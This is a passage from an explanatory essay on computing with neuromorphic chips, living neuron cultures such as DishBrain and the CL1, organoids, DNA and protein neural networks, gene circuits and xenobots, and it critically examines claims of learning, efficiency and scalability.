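v ← λv + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is 1 for an input that has just sent a pulse and 0 for one that hasn't. The leak is set by λ, a number below 1. When v passes a threshold, the neuron sends its own pulse and v resets to zero. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and one input with a weight of 0.4 sends a pulse at every step. Then v goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so the neuron fires at the third step. If only a few neurons fire at any moment, most of the chip uses very little energy.

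Neuromorphic chips do not have to be mortal in Hinton's sense. Intel's Loihi 2 is digital, so a program can move from one Loihi 2 to another. BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits that differ from chip to chip, which makes it closer to what Hinton describes.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections, and draws at most 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and roughly 800 to 7,000 times as many connections, based on estimates from about 100 trillion to nearly 1,000 trillion. Intel claims more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about twice or more the roughly 7.6 trillion implied by the ratings for NVIDIA's Rubin chip. However, the two companies measure different kinds of operation under different conditions.

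Language models have run on neuromorphic hardware only at a much smaller scale. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, whereas Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many. In preliminary results, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small conventional chip and used half the energy.

Training is one obstacle. Backpropagation relies on calculating how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly, but a neuron with a threshold either fires or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. They often train on conventional chips, in which case the energy saving applies only when the finished model runs.

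## Living neurons grown on electrodes

A few companies and laboratories compute with living neurons instead of imitating them in silicon. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of the Australian company Cortical Labs, argues that nervous systems are the only platform known to have produced general intelligence. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a general intelligence made with living cells might arrive before one made without them, because biological systems are efficient and were shaped by evolution.

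Whole brains, which grew inside bodies and had years of experience, show that neurons can support general intelligence. Neurons grown in a dish are the same material but lack a brain's arrangement. The fact that brains are made of neurons also gives no reason to think that silicon cannot support general intelligence.

Kagan makes a more testable claim in the news feature *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026). He says that biological networks cope better with noisy data than AI does and need much less data to learn. Cortical Labs has tried to demonstrate this with a video game.

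### How DishBrain plays Pong

DishBrain, a system that Kagan and colleagues described in 2022, plays a simplified version of Pong by moving a paddle up and down to return a ball. The researchers took cells from the brains of mouse embryos or grew human neurons from stem cells, then spread about a million cells in a single layer on an electrode array. The array has about 26,000 electrodes, but the equipment could record from only 1,024 at once, and the researchers used only eight to send signals to the cells. Mouse cultures were ready after about ten days, while one type of human culture took about 80.

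An ordinary computer runs the game and repeats the following steps:

1. It works out where the ball is relative to the paddle and stimulates one of the eight electrodes accordingly. This is place coding.
2. It signals the ball's distance by the rate of the pulses, which is rate coding. If p is 0 when the ball is at the far wall and 1 when it reaches the paddle's side, the rate is 4 + 36p pulses a second. A ball halfway across produces 22.
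3. It counts how often the cells fire in two groups of "motor" areas. More firing in one group moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. The game updates every hundredth of a second.
4. If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. If it misses, the cells receive pulses at random places and times for four seconds, then four seconds of silence, and the ball starts again in a random direction.

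The software adjusts for differences in the natural activity of the two motor groups, because otherwise the more active one would keep moving the paddle in the same direction. The software has no trained weights, so any learning has to happen in the cells.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. Their three main controls were dishes with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulation in which random noise moved it. Over 399 sessions, the average number of hits before a miss rose significantly only for the cultures that received signals. In the last fifteen minutes, both the mouse and the human cultures averaged more hits before a miss than every control.

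Some details make the result less impressive. The human cultures started out worse than the empty dishes, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Even late in a session, the mouse cultures were not significantly better than the empty dishes at hitting the first ball. The 239 sessions in which cultures played came from only nine mouse and eleven human cultures, and repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent evidence. The researchers did not assign the experiments at random, and they knew which condition they were running.

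Cultures also did not reliably improve from one day to the next and seemed to learn the game again each session. Kagan and colleagues suggest this is because the cells came from, or resembled, the brain's cortex, which does not specialise in long-term memory.

### Why random pulses might teach a neuron

A dish of cells has no obvious reason to care about a ball. Kagan and colleagues designed their feedback around the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. According to the theory, any system that maintains itself apart from its surroundings acts to keep down a quantity F, its free energy, which is never lower than its "surprise":

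F ≥ −ln p(o)

Here p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to an input o. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. A system can reduce F by improving its model or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. No model can predict the random pulses that follow a miss, so a culture that follows the principle should come to fire in ways that avoid misses. "Model" and "surprise" are mathematical terms here and do not imply that the cells have beliefs about the game.

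The researchers tested the importance of feedback in another 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual feedback. A second group received silence instead of the random pulses after a miss, and no pulses after a hit. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. The second group did worse than these cultures but better than the third. Signals about the ball's position did not produce learning unless the cells' activity also changed what happened next. Similarly, the passive kitten in Held and Hein's carousel learned little from what it saw.

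The experiment supports the need for a closed loop better than it supports the free energy principle. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the ordinary signals and lasted four seconds, so their strength or duration could have mattered as much as their unpredictability. The silent condition changed the feedback after both hits and misses, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Kagan and colleagues also mention a more conventional explanation, in which regular pulses after a hit strengthen the connections that were just active and random pulses after a miss disrupt them. They call their evidence for the free energy principle supportive but not conclusive.

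### The dispute over "learning" and "sentience"

The paper's title says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", which Kagan and colleagues define as only responsiveness to "sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Their definition doesn't require the capacity to feel, which is what most people mean by sentience. A thermostat that adjusts to a household's habits would nearly meet their definition.

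Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the article had received positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists. The DishBrain team replied that it had taken care not to oversell the work, agreed that accurate communication was important, and called for researchers to settle on standard definitions. The team defended "sentience" as a technical term, but a reader who sees only the article's title cannot know the definition.

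Other critics questioned whether the cells were playing at all. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, called Pong essentially a metaphor. It argued that regular pulses reinforced random firing that happened to be in the right direction, and that the researchers could have displayed the same signals in hundreds of other ways. The signals could have been displayed differently, but so could those of a computer program that receives the ball's position as a pair of numbers. Reinforcing lucky actions is also an ordinary form of learning. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022), which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, accepted that the cells changed their responses but called them simple circuit responses, not "SciFi style intelligence".

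If learning means that behaviour improves with experience, the cultures probably learned, though only for the length of a session. Later analyses by the same group fit this view. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) found that activity at 30 representative recording sites became more closely correlated during play but not during rest. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) links better play to closer alignment between the sensory and motor areas. However, resting cultures received no pulses, so the comparison with rest cannot separate the effects of learning from those of stimulation.

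### Neurons against three learning algorithms

The 2025 study also compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each move will bring, while A2C and PPO directly adjust the probability of each move. An average culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so Khajehnejad and colleagues gave each algorithm 70 rallies. They trained each algorithm 150 times from different random starting weights and compared the results with 174 sessions from human cultures and 110 from mouse cultures.

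They also gave the algorithms three kinds of input: an image of 40 by 40 pixels, the coordinates of the ball and paddle, or the ball's position alone. The cultures averaged the most hits per rally in every comparison. The table gives p-values for the change in this average between the first five minutes and the last fifteen. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if there were no real change, and researchers usually regard values below 0.05 as significant.

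| Player | Image | Ball and paddle | Ball only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| A2C | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mouse cultures, own input | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |
| Human cultures, own input | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

These numbers show that the cultures improved and the algorithms did not detectably improve, but they do not measure how well either played. When given ball and paddle coordinates, A2C and PPO hit the ball more often than the human cultures in the first five minutes. Even when given only the ball's coordinates, A2C had a higher percentage of long rallies than the human cultures in the last fifteen minutes.

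All three algorithms overtook the cultures when Khajehnejad and colleagues let them play tens of thousands of games using images. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, had already reported that all three improved over 11,000 games. At 70 rallies in 20 minutes, a culture would need about 48 hours of continuous play to complete 10,000 rallies, but DishBrain's cells did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing at a time, probably because the dish warmed up and liquid evaporated. The comparison with algorithms therefore supports the claim that cultures have an advantage in early learning, but not that they end up more skilled.

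Even the early advantage is uncertain, because DishBrain's electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the algorithms' simpler inputs did not. In the version with coordinates, the algorithms received only the change since the previous frame, which shows how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are. In the ball-only version, they received no information about the paddle. The networks for both versions also had no hidden layers. The images contained more information, but learning to interpret 1,600 pixels in 70 games is hard in itself.

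Khajehnejad and colleagues searched for better settings for the algorithms, but these made little difference. They left model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the game and usually need fewer trials, for future work. They did test a program based on Friston's theory. It ran on an ordinary computer and learned faster than the standard algorithms. Some of the cultures' advantage may therefore come from how they learn rather than what they are made of.

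Employees of Cortical Labs, which sells a computer based on this work, helped write the study, as did academics who collaborate with the company. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison with stronger algorithms and matching inputs, although these ties to the company do not make the results wrong.

### The CL1 and Doom

That computer is the CL1, a box that keeps neurons alive on an electrode array and connects them to software. Each unit costs about $35,000. According to Spichak, customers can buy one and grow their own cells, use one remotely, or pay Cortical Labs to run an experiment for them. The company has racks of CL1 units in Melbourne and Singapore. Current uses include testing how experimental drugs affect the way cells learn, for which human neurons have an advantage over chips.

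In early 2026 a graduate student at a hackathon programmed the CL1 to play *Doom*, a 1993 game in which the player moves through a maze and shoots monsters. Kagan presented this as evidence that people outside his laboratory can build things with the CL1. Spichak reports that people with little experience can build a similar demonstration in seven to ten days.

The *Doom* demonstration is weaker evidence about what the neurons can do. The game produces a full picture many times a second, far more than a small set of electrodes can pass on, so conventional software has to reduce the picture to a few signals and turn the cells' firing into moves. If that software also learns, it could be responsible for much of the play. Spichak does not report how much the software and the cells each contributed, or how well the system played, so we cannot credit the play to the neurons alone. A useful control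 would keep the software and replace the cells' firing with random signals or none. If the system then played much worse, the cells were contributing something.

### Organoids and Braille

DishBrain's cells grew in a flat layer. Other researchers use organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, in which neurons can connect in more directions. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to organoids about half a millimetre wide, each on eight electrodes.

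Working from the University of Bristol, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) used this service in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across 26 raised Braille letters, pressing to five depths and repeating each combination ten times, for 1,300 recordings. The researchers divided the sensor's surface into eight areas, one for each electrode. The amount and timing of contact in an area determined the number, length, strength and delay of the pulses at its electrode. They then counted the organoid's electrical spikes for half a second and gave the eight counts to a classifier, a program that learned to match patterns of counts to letters.

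The classifier recognised 61% of letters on average with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing. But it scored 82% when the researchers gave it the pulse settings directly, without an organoid. The pulses already contained the information needed to identify the letters, and one organoid lost some of it while three together roughly preserved it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids helped in a different way, by making the system more resistant to errors. They corrupted half of the channels and compared the two systems again:

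| Type of error | Three organoids | No organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% |
| Gaussian (bell-curve) noise | 83% | 55% |
| Uniform noise | 82% | 67% |
| Missing values | 72% | 59% |
| Outliers | 68% | 65% |

The researchers added these errors to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the test does not show that living tissue filtered out noise. Three organoids also provide three sets of readings, and extra readings make almost any system more robust. Giving the classifier three separately corrupted copies of the pulse settings would be a fairer comparison. The organoids received no feedback, and only the classifier, which ran on an ordinary computer, had to learn anything.

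### Scaling up to a brain

Published figures for the CL1 conflict. Some reports give 200,000 neurons per unit and others 800,000. Some say a unit uses less power than a calculator, while others give 25 watts. With 200,000 neurons, matching the 86 billion in a human brain would take

86,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 430,000 units.

The table works out the power and purchase price at 25 watts and $35,000 a unit.

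| Neurons per unit | Units | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 430,000 | 10.8 megawatts | $15.1 billion |
| 800,000 | 107,500 | 2.7 megawatts | $3.8 billion |

Eleven megawatts is only about 1% of the power of the largest AI data centre, so electricity would not rule the project out. But it is more than half a million times what a brain uses, and about 190 times what Rubin chips would need for the arithmetic under the highest of Carlsmith's plausible estimates. Storing every connection in fast memory would raise the chips' total considerably.

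The cells are not to blame for this. At the brain's average power per neuron, the cells in one unit would need

20 watts ÷ 86,000,000,000 × 200,000 ≈ 0.00005 watts,

or about 50 microwatts. Nearly all of the 25 watts therefore goes to life support and electronics. This may also explain the comparison with a calculator, if it refers to the cells and the higher figure to the whole unit. One unit that could support 20 million neurons on the same 25 watts would cut the total a hundredfold, so the inefficiency is partly an engineering problem. For now, buyers of a CL1 do not get the brain's famous efficiency.

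What a nervous system can do depends heavily on how its neurons connect, so even 86 billion neurons in 430,000 boxes would not amount to a brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly as many as DishBrain has cells, yet it can fly, find flowers and return to its hive. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer of cells allows far fewer connections than even a small animal's brain. Neurons in different boxes cannot grow connections to one another, so they would have to communicate through electrodes and cables. DishBrain had one input electrode for about every 125,000 cells.

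### Keeping cultures alive and training them

Organoids can fit more connected neurons into one place, but they stop growing early. *Emerging brain organoids* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual size as 3 to 4 millimetres. They have no working blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside. Doubling an organoid's diameter gives it eight times the volume to feed but only four times the surface to feed it through. A human brain has the volume of about 36,000 organoids 4 millimetres wide. Researchers have connected organoids to a blood supply by transplanting them into rats, but have not yet grown a working blood supply in the dish.

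Cultures also die. Those in a CL1 last up to about six months, and FinalSpark's organoids can remain active for around 100 days under good conditions. An installation of 430,000 units would need about 860,000 new cultures a year, or some 2,400 a day. Each replacement would have to learn from scratch, because nobody can read out the strengths of a culture's connections and copy them into another. This is a literal case of what Hinton calls mortal computation, in which learned knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

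Cultures that receive the same treatment can still turn out differently. In DishBrain, cells settled unevenly on the chip, and cultures with very lopsided activity never did better than the controls. Zhao and colleagues report that self-organising organoids vary greatly. Growth factors that steer the cells towards one brain region make organoids more alike, but they add cost and may limit what the tissue can do. Anyone running many units would have to adjust the software to each culture and readjust it as the cells changed.

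Fred Jordan, a founder of FinalSpark, told Spichak that training is the biggest challenge. Nobody has a counterpart to backpropagation for living neurons, because experimenters cannot see most of the connections or set their strengths. DishBrain's cultures received one kind of signal after a hit and another after a miss, and the cells had to adjust many thousands of connections in response. This was enough for modest progress at Pong, but it is hard to see how two signals could teach a culture to translate a contract. The connections also keep changing when nobody is training the culture.

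Thomas Hartung, a biocomputing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak that a system that learns might need several years of training, as people do. With present lifetimes, the culture would die long before its training finished. Hartung expects the research to be useful mainly for designing better neuromorphic chips. Jordan is more optimistic and predicts that in ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today".

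## Engineered cells and molecules that compute

Cells other than neurons also process information. Most cells respond to combinations of chemical signals, and the biologist Dennis Bray wrote in 1995 that their interacting proteins act like neural networks trained by evolution. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* (Britto Bisso, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) develops this comparison and reviews attempts to build such networks deliberately. This work belongs to synthetic biology, which designs biological parts and systems that do not exist in nature. Some of the field's supporters hope to improve human brains, while others want to build minds from chemicals.

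### Church on enhanced and hybrid brains

George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *On the Future of Computation, Synthetic Biology, and Life with George Church* (2020) that synthetic biology, in which he included enhanced human intelligence, has a "steeper upward slope" than inorganic computing. He expected a hybrid of people, large datasets and silicon computers to outperform any of them alone. He later told Pickard (2024), in *Q&A*, that he thinks cognitively advanced "computers" are "more likely to be human than they're going to be silicon".

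One of Church's arguments is about energy. In an interview with Matthew Allen for *Harvard Design Magazine*, he compared the brain's 20 watts with the 200,000 watts of Watson, the IBM machine that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In the podcast he put such machines at 100,000 watts. By either figure, the brain uses thousands of times less power, but Watson won its match in 2011, and the brain's advantage over a current chip is much less certain. Church also mentioned a millionfold advantage, but when the host asked about it, he explained that it applied to copying data stored as DNA, which does not show that living tissue uses less energy to think.

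Whether biotechnology is improving faster than electronics depends on the measure. Church pointed out that the price of reading a human genome had fallen from $3 billion to $300. Over roughly two decades, it halved about every ten months, which is faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. But reading DNA is far from building something that thinks, and engineered gene circuits have grown much more slowly.

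Church has also proposed growing brains. Data Science Central's *A Wetware Approach to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* reports a 2018 talk in which he said researchers were "well on our way to reproducing every kind of structure in the brain". The article imagines a 25-kilogram brain running on about 100 watts, but at the human brain's power per kilogram it would need about 385 watts, which matches the 8,000 calories a day the article also gives. Organoids, however, still stop growing at a few millimetres.

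Church's remaining argument is social. He expects silicon systems to gain rights as they approach human ability, including a right not to be unplugged, and thinks these rights and the systems' risks will discourage investment. Meanwhile, regulators are approving more gene therapies. He called his forecast "just a guess". But an enhanced person has full rights from the start, so concern about rights should restrict experiments on people at least as much as it restricts work on silicon systems.

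Church expected AGI on several substrates, including silicon. He guessed that the first would be "very close to what we have right now" and would at first be a stunt, and he thought people would eventually choose the most economical material. Language models have since become large commercial products, so any stunt stage was short. It is also unclear whether biological enhancement counts as artificial intelligence, because a person whose memory improves after gene therapy is still a person. Church avoids this question by stretching "artificial intelligence" to cover any intelligence our ancestors lacked, even the behaviour of corporations, which is broader than most definitions of AGI.

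### Damiano and Stano on minds that make themselves

Luisa Damiano and Pasquale Stano start from a theory of life instead of a trend. Damiano and Stano (2021), in *A Wetware Embodied AI?*, draw on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognition belongs to systems that continually produce and maintain themselves.
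2. Living bodies do this through metabolism, a network of chemical reactions that makes the network's own parts.
3. Robots imitate a body's movements and anatomy but lack this organisation.
4. Therefore researchers who want to recreate natural cognition should build it chemically, from synthetic cells.

Synthetic cells are tiny compartments that researchers assemble from molecules to reproduce some functions of a living cell. Damiano and Stano acknowledge that current synthetic cells are not autopoietic (able to produce and maintain themselves). They list as open questions which materials to use and how to tell whether a synthetic cell has any cognition, since the Turing test measures only outward behaviour.

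*Wetware Network-Based AI* (Damiano, Fleres and colleagues, 2025) extends the programme to agents built from synthetic chemical networks. It proposes a roadmap for chemical neural networks and "protocellular" agents, which would resemble very simple cells. *Steps to Chemically Embodied Cognition* (Stano, 2025) suggests combining a theory of self-maintaining chemical networks with active inference, an account of action related to the free energy principle behind DishBrain. A synthetic cell that anticipated changes instead of only reacting to them might then count as a minimal case of cognition.

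Jaeger drew a similar conclusion from self-production. The same reply applies, since software may lack self-production and still do intellectual work. A bacterium makes and repairs itself but cannot do intellectual work, so self-production is not enough for general intelligence. Damiano and Stano would have to show that it is necessary, but their first premise assumes this for cognition. They are also aiming for less than AGI, since Damiano and colleagues have in mind robots that need "minimal, adaptive, and substrate-sensitive intelligence".

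### How DNA strands add and compare

Chemical neural networks already exist, though none produces itself. The best developed use DNA outside any cell. A strand of DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, in which A pairs with T and C pairs with G, and two strands with matching letters stick together. If one strand is longer than its partner, a few letters at the end stay unpaired. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, calls this unpaired stretch a toehold. A free strand can attach there and take over the pairings one at a time until the shorter strand falls off. The released strand can then start the next reaction, so it works as a signal.

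The numbers in such a circuit are concentrations. An artificial neuron needs these steps:

1. **Multiplying.** An input strand releases signal strands from a stock of "weight" molecules. The size of the stock sets the weight, because an empty stock releases nothing more.
2. **Adding.** Several inputs release the same kind of signal strand, so the amounts add up in the liquid.
3. **Comparing.** Threshold molecules absorb a fixed amount of the signal. Whatever remains opens a reporter molecule, which glows.

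A tube computes the logical function "and" if its two inputs have weights of 0.6 and 0.7 and its threshold molecules absorb 1.0. Either input alone releases too little to exceed the threshold, so the tube stays dark. Both together release 1.3, which leaves 0.3 for a further reaction to amplify.

A concentration can't fall below zero, so the DNA circuits that Britto Bisso and colleagues review have no negative weights. This matters because the three-unit circuit described earlier, which responds when exactly one of two inputs is on, needed a weight of −1. Chemists can approximate subtraction with a second molecule that binds the first and disables it, and *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* describes an enzyme-driven DNA network with one negative weight. But *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) reports that robust negative weights are still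 under development.

Many newer circuits replace the fixed threshold with a method called winner-take-all. Each category has its own signal strand, and strands from different categories cancel one another in equal amounts. If the total for "6" is 1.3 and the total for "7" is 1.1, only 0.2 of the "6" signal remains, and the circuit amplifies it to full strength.

The first DNA neural network, in 2011, had four neurons and recalled four-bit patterns. In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at Caltech built one that classified images of handwritten digits. Each image was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 filled pixels, and a different DNA strand represented each pixel. According to innovations report's *Test tube artificial neural network recognizes 'molecular handwriting'*, a version that distinguished 6s from 7s identified all 36 test digits correctly. A larger version distinguished nine digits and still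 identified some images correctly with 30 of the 100 pixels flipped. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* reports that another group later sorted 144-bit inputs into 32 categories.

### A test tube that learns from examples

An ordinary computer calculated the weights of the 2018 network, and the researchers mixed the molecules to match. Cherry and Qian spent seven years on a network that forms its own weights, which they published in *Nature* in September 2025. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* describes its memories as "molecular wires" that chemical signals switch on. Learning works like this:

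1. The network receives strands for the filled pixels of an example, together with a label that gives the digit.
2. Each combination of pixel and label produces an activator, which switches on some of the weight molecules linking that pixel to that digit.
3. Further examples switch on more of them, so the concentrations become a record of the training.
4. The network then receives a new image without a label. The active weights release their signals, the digits' totals compete, and the winner produces a colour, for example red for 0 and blue for 1.

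In simplified form, the weight between pixel i and digit j grows with the number of times the two have occurred together:

wᵢⱼ ∝ number of examples of digit j that contain pixel i

If a pixel is filled in seven examples of 0 and two examples of 1, it later counts three and a half times as much towards 0 as towards 1. The rule adds up how often each pixel and digit occur together and never measures an error, so it is much weaker than backpropagation.

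The experiments in Cherry's dissertation covered three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. *A profile in courage*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the accuracy as 53% to 81%, depending on the digit. If those figures come from the two-digit tests, the lowest is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The essay adds that the memory lasted several days, or months when frozen. Huang and Noh describe the network as retrainable but "use-once". Researchers can apparently train a fresh tube of the same design on different digits, but they cannot reset a used one.

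With 100 pixels and two digits, the network has 200 possible weights. It uses about 1,200 types of strand, or six per weight. At that ratio, a chemical copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would need almost 17 trillion types. If the strands were 22 letters long, they would use nearly every possible sequence, and many would differ by a single letter and bind to the wrong partners. Longer strands would allow more variety, but Huang and Noh report that unwanted reactions already increase as networks grow.

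### Perceptein, a protein network inside human cells

DNA strands in a tube have little contact with the machinery of a living cell. In *A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells*, Chen, Linton and colleagues (2024) built a winner-take-all circuit from proteins and ran it inside human embryonic kidney cells. They named it "perceptein", after the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

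The outputs are proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins. Each protease starts out in two inactive halves, and the input proteins help the halves to join. An input divides itself among the available halves, so their proportions set the weights. For the first input, the weight towards output 1 is

w₁₁ = N₁₁ ÷ (N₁₁ + N₁₂)

where N₁₁ and N₁₂ are the amounts of the halves that link this input to outputs 1 and 2. With three times as much N₁₁ as N₁₂, the weight is 0.75. A completed protease protects its own kind by cutting off a tag that marks it for destruction. It also disables the rival protease, so a small lead tends to grow.

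Chen and colleagues tested whether the cells could detect which of two input proteins was more abundant. The winning protease dimmed one of two fluorescent proteins. Changing the amounts of the parts shifted the point where the decision switched, and a third protease added a third category. In another version, one outcome made the cell destroy itself, which might one day help a therapy kill diseased cells and spare healthy ones.

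| | DNA network (2025) | Perceptein (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Strands for 100 pixels | Two proteins |
| Outputs | One of two colours | One of two proteases, or of three in a larger version |
| Size | About 1,200 types of strand | 8 starting proteins, which form 158 molecular species |
| Time | Minutes to hours | In simulation, a clear lead within 3 hours and full output in about 100 |
| What it classified | Pairs of handwritten digits | Which protein was more abundant |
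| Who set the weights | The network, from labelled examples | The researchers |

In simulations, the circuit separated inputs that differed by 10%. When Chen and colleagues added random variation, it separated inputs that differed by 20% about 95% of the time. But real cells gave a graded response instead of a clean choice, possibly because they took up varying amounts of the circuit's parts.

The number of starting proteins in the full design also grows quickly. A circuit with m inputs and n outputs needs m + n + mn of them, so two inputs and two outputs take 8. A circuit that handled the DNA network's 100 pixels as inputs and two digits as outputs would need 302, along with far more control over protein production than biologists now have.

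### Noise, burden and mutation

Most engineered circuits in cells are gene circuits, sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off. The first, in 2000, had two and three genes. In a blog post, *The Moore's Law of Synthetic Gene Circuits*, the synthetic biologist Gabrielli counts 13 genes in the largest circuit in a single strain and says the number doubles about every 7.2 years. A circuit that reproduced a digital display in 2020 had 63 regulators, but its designers had to divide it among seven strains of bacteria.

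At that pace, a circuit would reach 20,000 genes, roughly the number in the human genome, in about 76 years. Gabrielli imagines annual doubling instead, which would take about ten years and, he suggests, produce intelligent life. But gene count is a poor measure of intelligence, since the roundworm *C. elegans* also has about 20,000 genes and only 302 neurons. The human genome helps build a brain, but most of the computing takes place in the brain's connections.

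Several things keep circuits small. One is noise. Molecules meet at random, and a quantity that averages n molecules typically varies by about √n, or a fraction

1 ÷ √n

of the average. With 10,000 molecules the variation is 1%, with 100 it is 10%, and with 25 it is 20%, as large as the difference perceptein needed to choose reliably. Making more molecules reduces noise but uses more of the cell's resources.

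Every foreign gene competes with the cell's own genes for ribosomes, the machines that make proteins. Gabrielli cites models in which bacteria can spare only about 10% to 20% of their protein production for foreign proteins. If each gene in a circuit took 1%, there would be room for 10 to 20 genes. An overloaded cell also grows more slowly, which changes the concentrations in the circuit and can disrupt its behaviour. Biologists call this strain on the cell metabolic burden.

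Burden in turn makes mutation more damaging. A cell whose circuit breaks has more resources for growth, so natural selection favors it over cells with working circuits. Suppose one bacterium in a million has a broken circuit and divides 10% faster than the rest. Broken cells would make up half the population after about 200 generations, or roughly four days if each generation takes half an hour.

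None of this sets a fixed limit for living matter. The natural network around a single human gene, Myc, includes about 3,000 genes. Gabrielli hopes that simpler cells will make room for larger artificial circuits, and researchers have already built a bacterium with only 473 genes. Researchers could also spread a circuit across more strains, though a fast-growing strain can crowd out the others.

### Slow reactions, many molecules

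Molecules in a tube have to drift together before they can react, so a DNA network needs minutes to hours for one classification. Running a large language model this way would be too slow to be practical. Suppose the model has 60 layers and writes an answer of 500 fragments. Each fragment depends on the one before, so the answer takes 30,000 consecutive steps. That would take about three weeks at a minute per step, or nearly three and a half years at an hour per step. The chip in the earlier example would need about five seconds.

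Most of the parallelism in Cherry and Qian's network improves precision rather than adding calculations, which weakens the usual reply that chemistry does a huge number of things at once. A droplet of the network holds billions of strands but only about a thousand types, so each type has about a million copies or more, which together represent a single number.

Leonard Adleman used the parallelism differently in 1994, when he had DNA search for a route that visits each of seven points once. Different strands represented different routes and formed at the same time. This method becomes impractical with more points because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Seven points have 5,040 orders, and 30 have about 2.7 × 10³². With 20 letters of DNA per point, one strand for every order of 30 points would weigh about 87 million tonnes.

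Unlike chips, cells also repair and copy themselves. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could in theory produce a billion descendants in ten hours, each with a copy of its circuit. This would make the hardware cheap to manufacture but harder to contain. The copies inherit the circuit's genes, but not everything its molecules have recorded. To reason as one system, a billion cells that each compare two proteins would need to exchange detailed information, but the chemical signals that bacteria send one another are slow and few. The DNA network that learns can't repair or copy itself. Perceptein works inside cells that can, but the researchers supplied its parts only temporarily, so the cells' descendants would gradually lose it.

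### Xenobots as bodies

Researchers have had more success using cells to build small bodies. Dwarkesh Podcast's *A billion years of evolution in a single afternoon* lists "biobots" among the payoffs Church sees ahead. The best-known examples are xenobots, clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre wide that Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues introduced in 2020. An evolutionary program on an ordinary computer tried arrangements of skin cells, which stay still, and heart muscle cells, which contract. The researchers then built some of the most promising designs, which could crawl across a dish and push small particles around.

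Nearly all of the design work happened on the computer before the xenobots existed. They have no nervous system, and their shape and the beating of their cells largely determine how they move. Later versions swim with tiny hairs and can heal cuts. In one experiment, a fluorescent protein changed colour permanently when a xenobot was exposed to blue light. The change recorded one bit of information, which the researchers read with a microscope, but it did not affect where the xenobot went.

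In 2021 the same group reported that xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. People had to supply the cells, and the process stopped after a few generations. A xenobot's cells, like any others, carry out a great deal of chemistry to stay alive, but engineers can direct very little of it. A xenobot therefore has far less ability to learn a task than a dish of neurons, though its body is more capable. Damiano and colleagues present their chemical networks as a complement to xenobots, which still rely on cells produced by evolution.

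## Intelligence spread through materials or across many devices

Intelligence "distributed through matter" can mean a material that does the computing itself, with no processor inside it, or one system running on many separate devices, each with an ordinary chip. Such a material is hard to train because nobody can set most of its internal properties directly. A system on many devices is easier to program, but its parts have to wait for one another's messages.

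### Materials that compute

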